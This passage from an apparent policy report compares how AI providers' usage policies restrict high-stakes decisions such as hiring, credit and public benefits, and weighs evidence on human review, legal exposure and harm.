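| Simulated AI advice | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate preference for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Total preference for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate preference against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
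| Total preference against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups alike when they received no biased advice. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices showed almost the same bias, and when it was completely biased, they went against it only about 10% of the time. Even participants who rated the advice as poor often followed it. Participants who first took a short test of unconscious bias chose somewhat more candidates who defied racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

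Because the four candidates were about equally good, any single recommendation looked reasonable, and the bias would have been clear only over many rounds. Reviewers of real hiring software have the same problem, and reading each CV more carefully would not solve it.

In other ways the experiment may make reviewers look worse than they are. The participants were not professional recruiters and had nothing at stake. In 15% of rounds they picked the unqualified candidate, whom the simulated AI never recommended, so some were not paying much attention. The researchers excluded those rounds.

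The evidence about people reviewing a language model's actual output is indirect, because Wilson and colleagues simulated the AI advice and most other studies of human oversight concern numerical risk scores. A language model can also explain its recommendation in fluent prose, which might help a reviewer find a mistake or persuade them not to look for one.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence. People can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, and reject a machine's good advice.

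Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city who often overruled an algorithm's advice on whom to release before trial. The researchers compared each judge's results with an estimate of the algorithm's results had it released the same share of defendants. The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

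The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. In a survey, these judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not consider. The less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

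*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Wisconsin in which a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in about half of 1,891 bail cases. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 25% of the cases where the judge saw it and 30% of those where the judge did not. Seeing it did not make the judge more accurate. But following the tool alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who would not have offended.

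Whether overruling the algorithm was a mistake varied by setting. In sentencing, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges departed from the algorithm's advice in systematic ways, and that adopting the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

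### Social workers who caught wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The algorithm scores each report from 1 to 20 based on government records about the family. A technical fault once gave it wrong data, so the screeners saw some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these with the scores the screeners should have seen.

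The screeners caught many of the scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of the cases where the true score was higher and in about 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families whose true score was higher, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests the screeners were right to be worried.

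Screeners were less good at catching false alarms. The tool marked the riskiest reports for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. Screeners still had the family investigated in 57% of the reports marked by mistake, compared with 66% of all marked reports.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial of a similar tool with 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and could consult the tool for a random selection of families. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among the children whose teams had the tool, although the teams investigated about the same share of families as before. They did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores, and their notes suggest that the tool let them concentrate on what had recently changed in a family.

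The trial compared people who had the tool with people who did not, so it is weaker evidence that people improve on an algorithm working alone. Grimon and Mills could only estimate how the algorithm would have done by itself. The teams did slightly better than a generous estimate of its performance, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

This research is the best reply to Green, because it shows that people can oversee an algorithm well if their employer gives them the means. But it addresses only half of Green's argument, since a policy that requires review without those means can still make a faulty tool look safe.

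### What made the difference

The screeners in Allegheny County could hear the caller's report and look up the original records, so they had evidence unaffected by the fault. The tool in Grimon and Mills's trial left out the current allegation, partly to remind workers that they had information it lacked. By contrast, the leasing staff who turned away Mikhail Arroyo could not see his full record, and Michigan's fraud investigators applied the same rules as the computer.

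De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also helped that the tool gave no reasons for its scores. If it had displayed a summary of the family's history, as a language model usually does, workers might have trusted the summary and not opened the file.

Reviewers also need the power to disagree. Mary Louis's references could not help her once the management company said it could not override her score. Formal authority may not be enough if using it is risky. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers face no career penalty for overruling a model and that they be required to give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. A tired reviewer is likely to agree if only disagreement requires paperwork.

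The time available for each case also matters. Participants in the hiring experiment had about a minute for each qualified candidate, while a quarter of the child protection teams' discussions lasted at least 15 minutes. At 15 minutes a case, one person can review about 30 cases in a working day. If an agency assigns that person 300 cases a day, each gets 90 seconds. Green also pointed to overseers' tight schedules and heavy caseloads in comments to the Financial Times (summarised by the Ford School, 2025).

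Feedback is the hardest condition to meet. A recruiter never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that person would have come to court. A reviewer can therefore approve mistaken refusals for years without noticing. An employer can partly solve this by having a second person check a sample of rejections, or by training reviewers on cases with known errors.

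Reviewers may also pay less attention as models improve. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua describes an experiment in which recruiters given a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their own performance. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

None of these studies varied all the conditions separately, so nobody knows which matters most. The child protection workers had nearly all of these conditions at once.

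### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers fix 30% of the errors, which leaves 70, but they also overturn 5% of the 900 correct recommendations, which adds 45. There are now 115 wrong decisions instead of 100.

The result depends on how often the model is wrong. The same reviewers would have these effects on 1,000 recommendations from other models:

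| Model's error rate | Errors before review | Errors left | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 140 | 40 | 180 |
| 10% | 100 | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| 2% | 20 | 14 | 49 | 63 |

Review reduces the number of errors only if:

share of errors caught ÷ share of correct recommendations overturned > correct recommendations ÷ errors

For the model that is wrong 10% of the time, the right-hand side is 900 ÷ 100, or 9. The reviewers' ratio is only 30 ÷ 5, or 6. If they overturned 3% of the correct recommendations instead of 5%, they would add only 27 errors, and review would help slightly. With the most accurate model, they would have to be 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one. A review rule that helps with today's model could therefore do harm with a more accurate one, unless the reviewers also improve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026)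 describes good oversight as reducing the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI.

Errors can also differ in whom they hurt. If all 1,000 recommendations are to refuse a benefit, the 45 added errors are payments to people who did not qualify. The agency loses money, but 30 fewer families go without help they were entitled to. Review then reduces harm to applicants, even though it makes the decisions less accurate overall. Anthropic's waiver for favourable benefit decisions makes sense on this view. In hiring, the added errors hurt other candidates.

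### Review as a way to assign responsibility

A review that never changes a decision can still establish who is responsible for it. If a loan officer signs every refusal, a court knows whom to question, and the provider can say that a person decided. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), the rule on automated decisions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation depends on whether a person took part, whereas the EU's AI Act requires the oversight to be effective. A person who approves everything may satisfy the data protection rule but doesn't provide the oversight that the AI Act requires.

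Holding reviewers responsible for their decisions can make them more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. But the algorithm can also give reviewers an excuse for mistakes. Albright, an economist who studied bail decisions, found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, probably because judges expected less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the same thing. The company can then blame a reviewer who in turn blames the model.

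The three explanations for providers' restrictions predict different review clauses. A provider that mainly wanted to reduce harm would specify the conditions under which reviewers catch errors, such as having enough time and access to the original evidence. One that mainly wanted legal protection would make someone at the customer's business responsible and require proof of review, in addition to any contract terms that shift the cost of claims. A provider guided by business interests would keep the requirement flexible and easy to meet, because time spent on review makes its model less attractive to customers.

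| What a clause could require | Main purpose | In Anthropic's clause? |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer with relevant training or experience | Both | Yes |
| Authority to change the result | Reducing harm | Yes |
| A named purpose or standard for the review | Both | Only that it be meaningful |
| A person who is responsible for the result | Assigning responsibility | Yes |
| A record of each review | Assigning responsibility | No |
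| Enough time, or a limit on caseload | Reducing harm | No |
| Evidence independent of the model | Reducing harm | No |
| Feedback or tests using known errors | Reducing harm | No |

OpenAI's clause, which says only "human review", specifies none of these.

Requiring a "qualified" reviewer probably does some good, because someone who knows nothing about lending can't tell a bad credit decision from a good one. But qualifications don't guarantee better decisions. The bail judges who improved on the algorithm had about as many years of experience as those who did worse. Requiring that the reviewer have authority to change the result is more clearly aimed at harm, because a provider that wanted only a signature would not need to require that authority.

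Anthropic also says that the reviewer "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result, which fits the legal-exposure explanation better. Yet the company does not require customers to keep a record of the review, though a provider preparing for lawsuits would have good reason to require one. The conditions it leaves out are mostly the ones that would cost customers the most, as the business explanation predicts.

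Some of the gaps are understandable, because one clause has to cover everything from a cashier's shifts to an asylum claim and could not sensibly set a minimum review time per case. It could still require customers to test whether their reviewers catch mistakes. For example, a benefits agency could add 20 cases with known errors to each month's work. If its reviewers caught only six, the agency would know that most of the model's mistakes were reaching families.

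## Whether the restrictions follow the wording and timing of the law

If providers write their policies with the law in mind, the policies should share distinctive wording with statutes, and providers should loosen them when legal risk falls. OpenAI and Anthropic do use phrases that almost certainly come from European law. But they loosened some of their rules on high-stakes decisions while US agencies were still actively enforcing discrimination law, and tightened them after most of that enforcement had stopped.

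### Which areas the lists share

The table compares the two companies' policies with the EU's list of high-risk uses and Colorado's list of consequential decisions. Most of the EU uses are in the EU AI Act's *Annex III*, and the Colorado list comes from Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026).

| Area | EU | Colorado | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
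| Employment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Education | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insurance | Life and health only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public benefits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Health care | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Housing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Courts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes (criminal decisions banned) |
| Migration | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Law enforcement | Yes | No | Yes, with approval | Decisions banned |
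| Critical infrastructure | Yes | No | Yes | Separate rules |
| Safety components of products | Yes | No | Yes | Separate rules |
| Biometrics | Yes | No | Separate bans | Separate bans |

Eleven of OpenAI's twelve areas overlap at least partly with the EU's list, and the twelfth, housing, is on Colorado's. Eight of Anthropic's eleven areas mainly concern decisions, and all eight appear on at least one of the legal lists. The other three mainly concern legal, medical and financial advice.

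This overlap is weak evidence of copying, because anyone listing the decisions that matter most to people would probably include jobs, homes, loans and medical care. Providers also wrote some of their lists first. Google named finance, law, employment, health care, housing, insurance and social welfare in March 2023. Colorado enacted its first AI law, with a very similar list, in May 2024, according to Alston & Bird. Colorado's legislators may have borrowed from the industry, or both may have drawn on older civil rights laws, which cover jobs, housing and credit.

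Unusual items shared by both lists are better evidence that OpenAI drew on the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's list of sensitive areas includes "product safety components", an odd entry beside areas of people's lives such as housing and education. It makes sense as a summary of Article 6 of the Act, which covers AI used as "a safety component of a product" (reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*). OpenAI also writes "migration", as the EU does, where an American lawyer would more likely write "immigration". OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies*, a set of rules for its AI agents, is even closer to the EU's wording and lists "management of critical infrastructure" and "safety components of products". OpenAI therefore probably worked from the EU's list.

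### Bans and review clauses that resemble the law

AI companies' usage policies copy the law most clearly where they ban particular methods. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited eight practices, including social scoring and predicting crimes from profiling alone. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict all eight in some form.

OpenAI's specific ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and education, and makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. The EU AI Act's ban has the same limits and exception. A landlord who used AI to read applicants' emotions on a video call could hurt them as much as an employer could, so a company concerned only with harm would have little reason to stop at workplaces and schools. On 29 January 2025, four days before the EU's bans took effect, OpenAI updated its policies to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", according to its changelog.

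Anthropic's policy of September 2023 already restricted social scoring, facial recognition and predictive policing. In June 2024 Anthropic added bans on manipulative techniques, exploiting vulnerable people, emotion recognition and using biometric data to infer sensitive traits. Its list of those traits, which includes trade union membership and philosophical beliefs, is almost identical to the one in the EU's AI Act. The new bans took effect about two weeks after EU governments gave the Act final approval. *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* also mentions that Anthropic was opening Claude.ai to EU users.

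The evidence on human review is less clear. In 2024 Anthropic required a qualified professional to review decisions, but did not require the review to be meaningful or the reviewer to have authority to change the result. Its November 2026 policy requires both. Colorado's new law also provides for meaningful human review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). California's privacy regulations have a similar test. Both states' rules take effect on 1 January 2027, seven weeks after Anthropic's.

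But European data protection authorities had used much the same test since 2017, so Anthropic did not need Colorado or California for the wording. The duties also differ, because Colorado lets people ask for a review after an unfavourable decision, while Anthropic requires one before anyone acts on the model's recommendation.

### Advice that requires a licence

OpenAI's rule on professional advice depends most directly on the law. It prohibits customers from building or offering tools that give others tailored advice "that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The rule therefore covers the kinds of advice that legislatures and licensing boards have decided need a licence, rather than kinds that OpenAI itself has judged risky enough.

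Oregon, for example, licenses people who prepare personal tax returns for a fee, while Texas does not. Under OpenAI's rule, a company selling an AI tax adviser would need to involve a licensed preparer in Oregon but probably not in Texas. A wrong deduction could cost a taxpayer $2,000 in either state. Anthropic names personal tax advice in its policy and requires a qualified reviewer in both states, who needs a licence only where the law requires one.

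OpenAI's rule can also become stricter without a change in its wording, because it extends to any service for which a state starts requiring a licence, whether or not there is new evidence of harm. In 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy unless a licensed professional delivers it, and Baker Donelson notes that Nevada and Utah have passed similar laws.

Licensing laws exist partly to protect people from bad advice, so a rule that follows them may still prevent harm. But OpenAI does not seem to have changed what its own chatbot tells people. Particle's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite* reports that when OpenAI introduced an earlier version of the clause in October 2025, executives said ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed, and journalists found that it still drafted legal documents. That version covered the "provision of tailored advice" in general.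 The 2026 version covers only those who build or offer tools for others, so it mainly makes them responsible for involving a professional. This fits the legal-exposure explanation better than the harm one. This evidence has little bearing on hiring or renting, since employers and landlords rarely need a professional licence to reject someone.

### How the rules changed as enforcement fell

Federal agencies began withdrawing from disparate impact enforcement in January 2025. If providers' restrictions followed that exposure alone, they should have become looser afterwards.

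| Took effect | Change | Direction | Federal enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI stopped requiring customers to register their applications | Looser | Active |
| June 2024 | Anthropic replaced bans on automated job, housing and financing decisions with qualified review and disclosure | Looser on paper | Active |
| December 2024 | Google limited its ban to decisions made without human supervision | Looser on paper | Active |
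| September 2025 | Anthropic limited its requirements to consumer-facing output | Looser | Falling |
| November 2026 | Anthropic extended its requirements to anyone making a listed recommendation | Stricter | Much weaker |
| November 2026 | OpenAI extended its rule from "decisions" to "actions" | Stricter | Much weaker |

Anthropic's 2023 policy fits the legal-exposure explanation best. Its bans on automated decisions covered jobs, housing and financing, the three areas where federal agencies then recognised disparate impact claims against private companies. But the policy also banned using AI for parole and sentencing decisions, where people can rarely sue for damages.

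The changes in 2024 may have been smaller than they look. A ban on automated decisions arguably never covered decisions that a person had properly reviewed. Google evidently read its own ban this way, because *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* described the new wording as a simplification that introduced no new policies. Anthropic's change also brought insurance and academic testing under its review requirement.

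The September 2025 change is the only one that matches the fall in enforcement. Anthropic announced that its high-risk requirements did not apply to "business to business interactions". An employer that used Claude internally to rank CVs could then argue that it needed no reviewer, because the applicants never saw the output. That same month, the EEOC told its staff to close pending disparate impact charges. Anthropic listed "regulatory developments" among its general reasons for the update, but attributed this change to growth in business use.

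Anthropic reversed course 14 months later, although federal enforcement had weakened further. Its 2026 policy also applies to the employer's internal ranking. The company made it easier to penalise customers too. It can now suspend a customer it only suspects of a violation, whereas the previous policy referred to violations it had learned of (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*).

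Consumer credit provides a more specific test because the CFPB removed disparate impact from its lending rules on 21 July 2026. That October, Anthropic published a policy that listed credit as a separate area and named interest rates, credit limits and credit scores. OpenAI also kept credit on its list. Neither company relaxed its rules for car loans or credit cards, so federal legal exposure alone does not explain those rules. But the test covers only three months, and both companies may have been waiting for the outcome of the lawsuit over the change.

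Anthropic's changes to its list of areas are harder to explain. Its 2024 policy listed seven areas, and the 2026 version lists eleven, including public benefits and immigration, which are both new. An agency that wrongly refuses someone in these two areas faces relatively little legal risk in the United States, so their addition fits the harm explanation. But the EU lists both, and Colorado lists essential government services, so Anthropic may have added them to match the law.

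Anthropic also dropped automated journalism from the list. AI-written articles can defame people, and the AI Act generally requires publishers to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. A provider that based its list on legal exposure or the EU's rules would have had reason to keep journalism. The new list focuses on advice and decisions about individuals, which may be why the company removed journalism.

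### Other causes of the 2026 changes

State law is a plausible cause of the stricter rules, because Colorado and California will soon start regulating automated decisions. But state legislators had been retreating too. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links Colorado's rewrite to the same worries about overregulation that led the EU to delay its rules and the Trump administration to attack state AI laws. The new law is weaker than the one companies had been preparing for, but stronger than what applied in 2026. Providers could reasonably have responded to either difference.

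The usage policy of SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok, appears to ban high-stakes automated decisions outright, but the company, then called xAI, sued over Colorado's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case could delay the new law's start. A usage policy puts duties on the provider's customers, while Colorado's law also puts some on developers. A company that wanted mainly to protect itself could sensibly support the policy and oppose the law.

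Private lawsuits may also have mattered. While federal agencies were withdrawing, Judge Lin let more claims against Workday proceed, so the risk to companies that sell hiring software was arguably rising. Anthropic's 2026 rules clearly cover such business tools. Anthropic has not given lawsuits as a reason, but it would be unlikely to do so while it could be sued itself.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) instead points to Claude's "longer, more independent work". The company added rules for models that control vehicles, machinery or medical devices, including a requirement that a qualified person be able to stop the equipment. OpenAI's change from "decisions" to "actions" probably has a similar cause. If a model only recommends evicting a tenant, the landlord can still notice a mistake before filing the papers. If an agent files them itself, the landlord loses that chance, which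 increases both the likely harm to the tenant and the landlord's legal risk. Improvements in agents therefore explain the timing well, but because they increase both risks, the timing doesn't show which one the providers had in mind.

Governments were also starting to pursue providers directly. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported, alleging that ChatGPT was unsafe for children and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI announced its new policy a week later, with clearer protections for children and teenagers. That left little time to write a policy in response, but Florida had brought a similar suit in June. The Federal Trade Commission had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry that began that summer, according to CBS News. These cases mainly concern what chatbots tell their users, so they explain the rules on children better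 than those on jobs and benefits.

The companies say that they were mostly clarifying existing rules. If so, they may have changed the wording without changing what they allowed, and the timing is weak evidence about their motives. Their explanation is believable for Google's update but less so for Anthropic's, because Anthropic excluded business-to-business uses in 2025 and included anyone making a listed recommendation in 2026. Even a real clarification can have consequences, because a company's clients and its own lawyers can now hold it to duties that the policy spells out, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*.

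### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

At least one provider has kept restrictions that cost it money and caused it legal trouble. On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The designation can make it harder for government agencies and defence contractors to use Claude. A federal appeals court upheld it in September, although a California court had found a parallel one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November.

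A company that chose its restrictions only to avoid legal trouble would probably have given way to the Pentagon. Business motives also explain Anthropic's refusal poorly, unless it expected to gain more customers or staff by refusing than it would lose. Its policy already lets it agree on different terms with government customers, so it could have made an exception for the Pentagon without changing the rules for anyone else.

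But the dispute concerns surveillance and weapons, not decisions about jobs, loans or benefits. A company can accept large losses over autonomous weapons and still base its hiring rules on legal advice. Requiring an employer to review a model's ranking also costs Anthropic much less than losing the Pentagon as a customer. No major customer is publicly known to have demanded that Anthropic drop the requirement.

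## Comparing restrictions, legal exposure and harm across domains

The history of the policies does not rule out any of the three explanations, but comparing domains is another way to test them. Anthropic and OpenAI each apply nearly the same rule to almost every domain they cover, so their rules do not consistently track either legal exposure or harm.

### The scores side by side

The table collects the scores from earlier sections for ten domains. These scores are judgments made for this report, and a reader could reasonably defend different ones in several rows.

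| Domain | Anthropic's restriction | OpenAI's restriction | Exposure | Harm | Harm from language models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Credit | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Housing | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Medical care | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Health insurance coverage | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Education | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Public benefits | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Criminal justice | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
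| Consumer prices | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Account closures | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Some rows required a choice of scores. Health care had an exposure score of 2, but injuries from negligent treatment scored 3, so medical care gets a 3 here and insurance coverage gets a 2. The criminal justice row uses the scores for policing because OpenAI's approval rule clearly covers the police but may not cover courts. The account closures row uses the scores for bank accounts, not platform accounts. OpenAI scores 0 for consumer prices because a slightly higher price probably doesn't affect anyone "materially".

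### What the correlations show

Kendall's tau-b measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), by comparing every pair of domains. Hiring and consumer prices count as agreement because hiring has both the stricter Anthropic rule and the higher exposure. Criminal justice and housing count as disagreement because criminal justice has the stricter rule but lower exposure.

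Ten domains make 45 pairs. For Anthropic's restrictions and legal exposure, 11 pairs agree and 3 disagree. Another 13 tie only on restriction, 9 tie only on exposure, and 9 tie on both. The formula, given in the documentation for SciPy, a scientific software library, ignores pairs that tie on both:

tau-b = (agree − disagree) ÷ √((agree + disagree + tied only on restriction) × (agree + disagree + tied only on exposure))

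= (11 − 3) ÷ √(27 × 23) ≈ 0.32

The same calculation gives the other three results.

| Provider | Restriction and exposure | Restriction and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| OpenAI | 0.28 | 0.47 |

Restrictions agree slightly better with harm than with legal exposure for both providers, but all four correlations could easily be due to chance. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values for Kendall's Rank Correlation Coefficient τ̂* gives 0.511 as the threshold for significance at the 5% level with ten items, but that threshold suits data without ties, and these scores have many. For small samples with ties, SciPy's documentation suggests a permutation test, which pairs the two columns in every possible order and counts how often they agree at least as well as in the actual data. For Anthropic, this happens in 28% of orderings for exposure and 18% for harm. For OpenAI,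 the figures are 30% and 19%.

Small changes to the scores also reverse the results:

| Change | Restriction and exposure | Restriction and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, using platform accounts instead of bank accounts | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Anthropic, using criminal courts instead of policing | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI, if its rule covers consumer prices | −0.13 | 0.00 |

Using platform accounts changes only the exposure score, from 2 to 0, but that is enough to make restrictions track exposure more closely than harm. The change for OpenAI only raises its restriction score for consumer prices from 0 to 1. All nine pairs in which OpenAI's rules agreed with harm involved consumer prices, so the correlation between its rules and harm disappears.

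Other disputed scores matter less. If a court restored disparate impact claims and agencies enforced them again, credit's exposure score would return to 3, but the correlation between Anthropic's restrictions and legal exposure would only fall from 0.32 to 0.31.

### Where exposure and harm diverge

Comparing domains that match on one score and differ on the other is more useful. Hiring, housing and medical care score 3 for exposure and 2 for harm. Credit, insurance coverage, education, criminal justice and account closures also score 2 for harm, but only 2 for exposure. Pairing each domain in the first group with each in the second gives 15 pairs, and in all of them the legal-exposure explanation predicts a stricter rule for the domain in the first group.

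Public benefits has the same exposure score as those five domains but a higher harm score, so the harm explanation predicts a stricter rule for benefits in each of the five pairs.

| Provider and explanation | Pairs | Stricter, as predicted | Same rule | Less strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, legal exposure | 15 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Anthropic, harm | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI, legal exposure | 15 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
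| OpenAI, harm | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

For Anthropic, the legal exposure and harm explanations each make as many correct predictions as wrong ones. The correct predictions all involve account closures, which Anthropic doesn't list, and the wrong ones involve criminal justice, which it bans. Neither explanation makes a correct prediction for OpenAI. Both providers mostly decide whether to cover a domain and then apply a standard rule, so the domains they leave out are more informative than the strictness of their rules.

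### Harm with little liability

Public benefits decisions are the clearest case of severe harm with limited liability. Discrimination law did not fit averaging mistakes like Michigan's, and immunity often blocks compensation under other US laws. Both providers still restrict the use of AI in benefits decisions, which their customers' legal exposure alone does not easily explain.

Such mistakes still happen. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes how Michigan denied Marie Noon Medicaid coverage in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system, although she was eligible. It took Noon, a "tech-savvy" former bank manager, months to get the decision reversed, and someone less confident with computers and paperwork might never have succeeded.

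In health insurance, the barrier is ERISA's limit on what patients can recover from an employer's plan. Both providers restrict these decisions too.

Platform accounts fit the legal-exposure explanation better. The father locked out of his Google account could have sued, but US courts usually dismiss such suits, and Anthropic has no general rule on closing platform accounts.

### Harm without restriction

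Rent-setting, the subject of the RealPage settlements, scores 3 for exposure and 2 for harm. Both explanations therefore predict that Anthropic would restrict it, but it is missing from Anthropic's list. Freezing bank accounts, as Wells Fargo's faulty filter did, is also missing. Because the list is closed, its restrictions don't extend to either use.

The rules can also fail to cover harm within a listed domain. Anthropic exempts fixed formulas, so its review requirement may not cover averaging, the best-documented cause of harm to benefit recipients.

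### Restriction where the evidence is thin

Anthropic's strictest rule covers criminal courts, which rate only 1 for both legal exposure and harm. Nobody has shown that COMPAS risk scores left defendants worse off, because researchers cannot know what sentence the same judge would have given the same person without the score.

The ban may be reasonable despite the thin evidence. A wrong prediction can keep someone in prison for years, so a provider worried about harm might not wait for proof. But Anthropic would then be acting on the possible severity of a mistake rather than on measured harm. Concern for its reputation would also lead to the same ban.

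The evidence in education is also mixed. In a field experiment at a selective college, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) tested whether it mattered which of two models produced the scores that admissions staff saw, and found no detectable effect. This rules out only one kind of harm, because both models could have learned the same bias from past admissions, and the choice of model could still have hurt individual applicants.

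### One rule for very different losses

Anthropic requires the same review whether a model changes a cashier's shifts or ends a family's food assistance. Suppose a model makes 10,000 recommendations of each kind, and 2% of each are wrong. A mistaken shift change costs the cashier $40, and mistakenly ending food assistance costs the family $600. Reviewers spend 15 minutes on each recommendation and catch half the mistakes.

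| | Shifts | Food assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before review | 200 | 200 |
| Total loss before review | $8,000 | $120,000 |
| Hours of review | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Loss prevented per hour | $1.60 | $24 |

An hour of review prevents 15 times as much loss in food assistance decisions as in shift decisions, so a provider that cared only about harm would ask for more review of the former and less of the latter. This is hard in practice because a provider writes one clause for thousands of customers and seldom knows how much a particular decision matters. A uniform rule is also easier for customers to understand, which fits the business explanation.

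### Does the evidence from older systems carry over?

Most of the harm in the table came from fixed formulas or older predictive systems, which providers' policies never governed. If the harm column counted only harm from language models, its correlation with restrictions would fall to 0.17 for Anthropic and 0.00 for OpenAI. Public benefits would drop from the highest harm score to 0. But that comparison would be lopsided, because the exposure scores would still include lawsuits over older software and human decisions.

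The older evidence is relevant partly because the same institutions are adopting the new systems. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) describes states using AI to process unemployment claims and court cases. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have paid for AI that looks for problems in food assistance cases, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

Those states also have a financial incentive to be strict. Under a 2025 federal law, most states that pay the wrong amount too often will eventually have to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of food assistance. The penalties start at an error rate of 6%, and the national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. A state that distributes $2 billion a year could owe up to $300 million. The rate counts overpayments and underpayments to families who receive benefits, so wrongly cutting a family off does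 not increase it. A financial adviser quoted by Blake warns that states could save money by demanding more proof, even from people who qualify.

Decisions based on fixed rules may be no easier to appeal than those based on predictions. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) notes that eligibility systems of both kinds often hide their reasoning from applicants. A family that doesn't know which income figure an agency used cannot easily correct it.

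*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) cites an analysis by Wang and co-authors of eight predictive tools, which found similar technical faults in finance, insurance, child welfare, medicine and criminal justice. One such fault is predicting the wrong thing, as the hospital algorithm did when it predicted cost instead of illness. An employer makes a similar mistake if it asks a language model to find candidates who resemble its current staff when it wants people who will do the job well.

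But a language model can avoid mistakes that a formula cannot. If it processed the file of a worker whose wages Michigan had averaged, it might identify the date she stopped working.

Language models also make less predictable mistakes. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested them on decisions about help for homeless people and found their judgments inconsistent when the models had no explicit information about risk. The result could depend on the choice of model, the wording of the prompt or a random setting. This could make harm harder to prove, because people whom a model misjudged for different reasons might have to argue their cases separately, whereas hundreds of thousands of Australians could challenge one unlawful formula together.

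The older cases are therefore better evidence of how institutions respond to a wrong result than of how often a current model produces one. This still matters, because much of the damage came from the response. In the Dutch childcare scandal, for example, parents were ruined by officials' demands for repayment, not by the model's choice of whom to check.

### Harm that restrictions may have prevented

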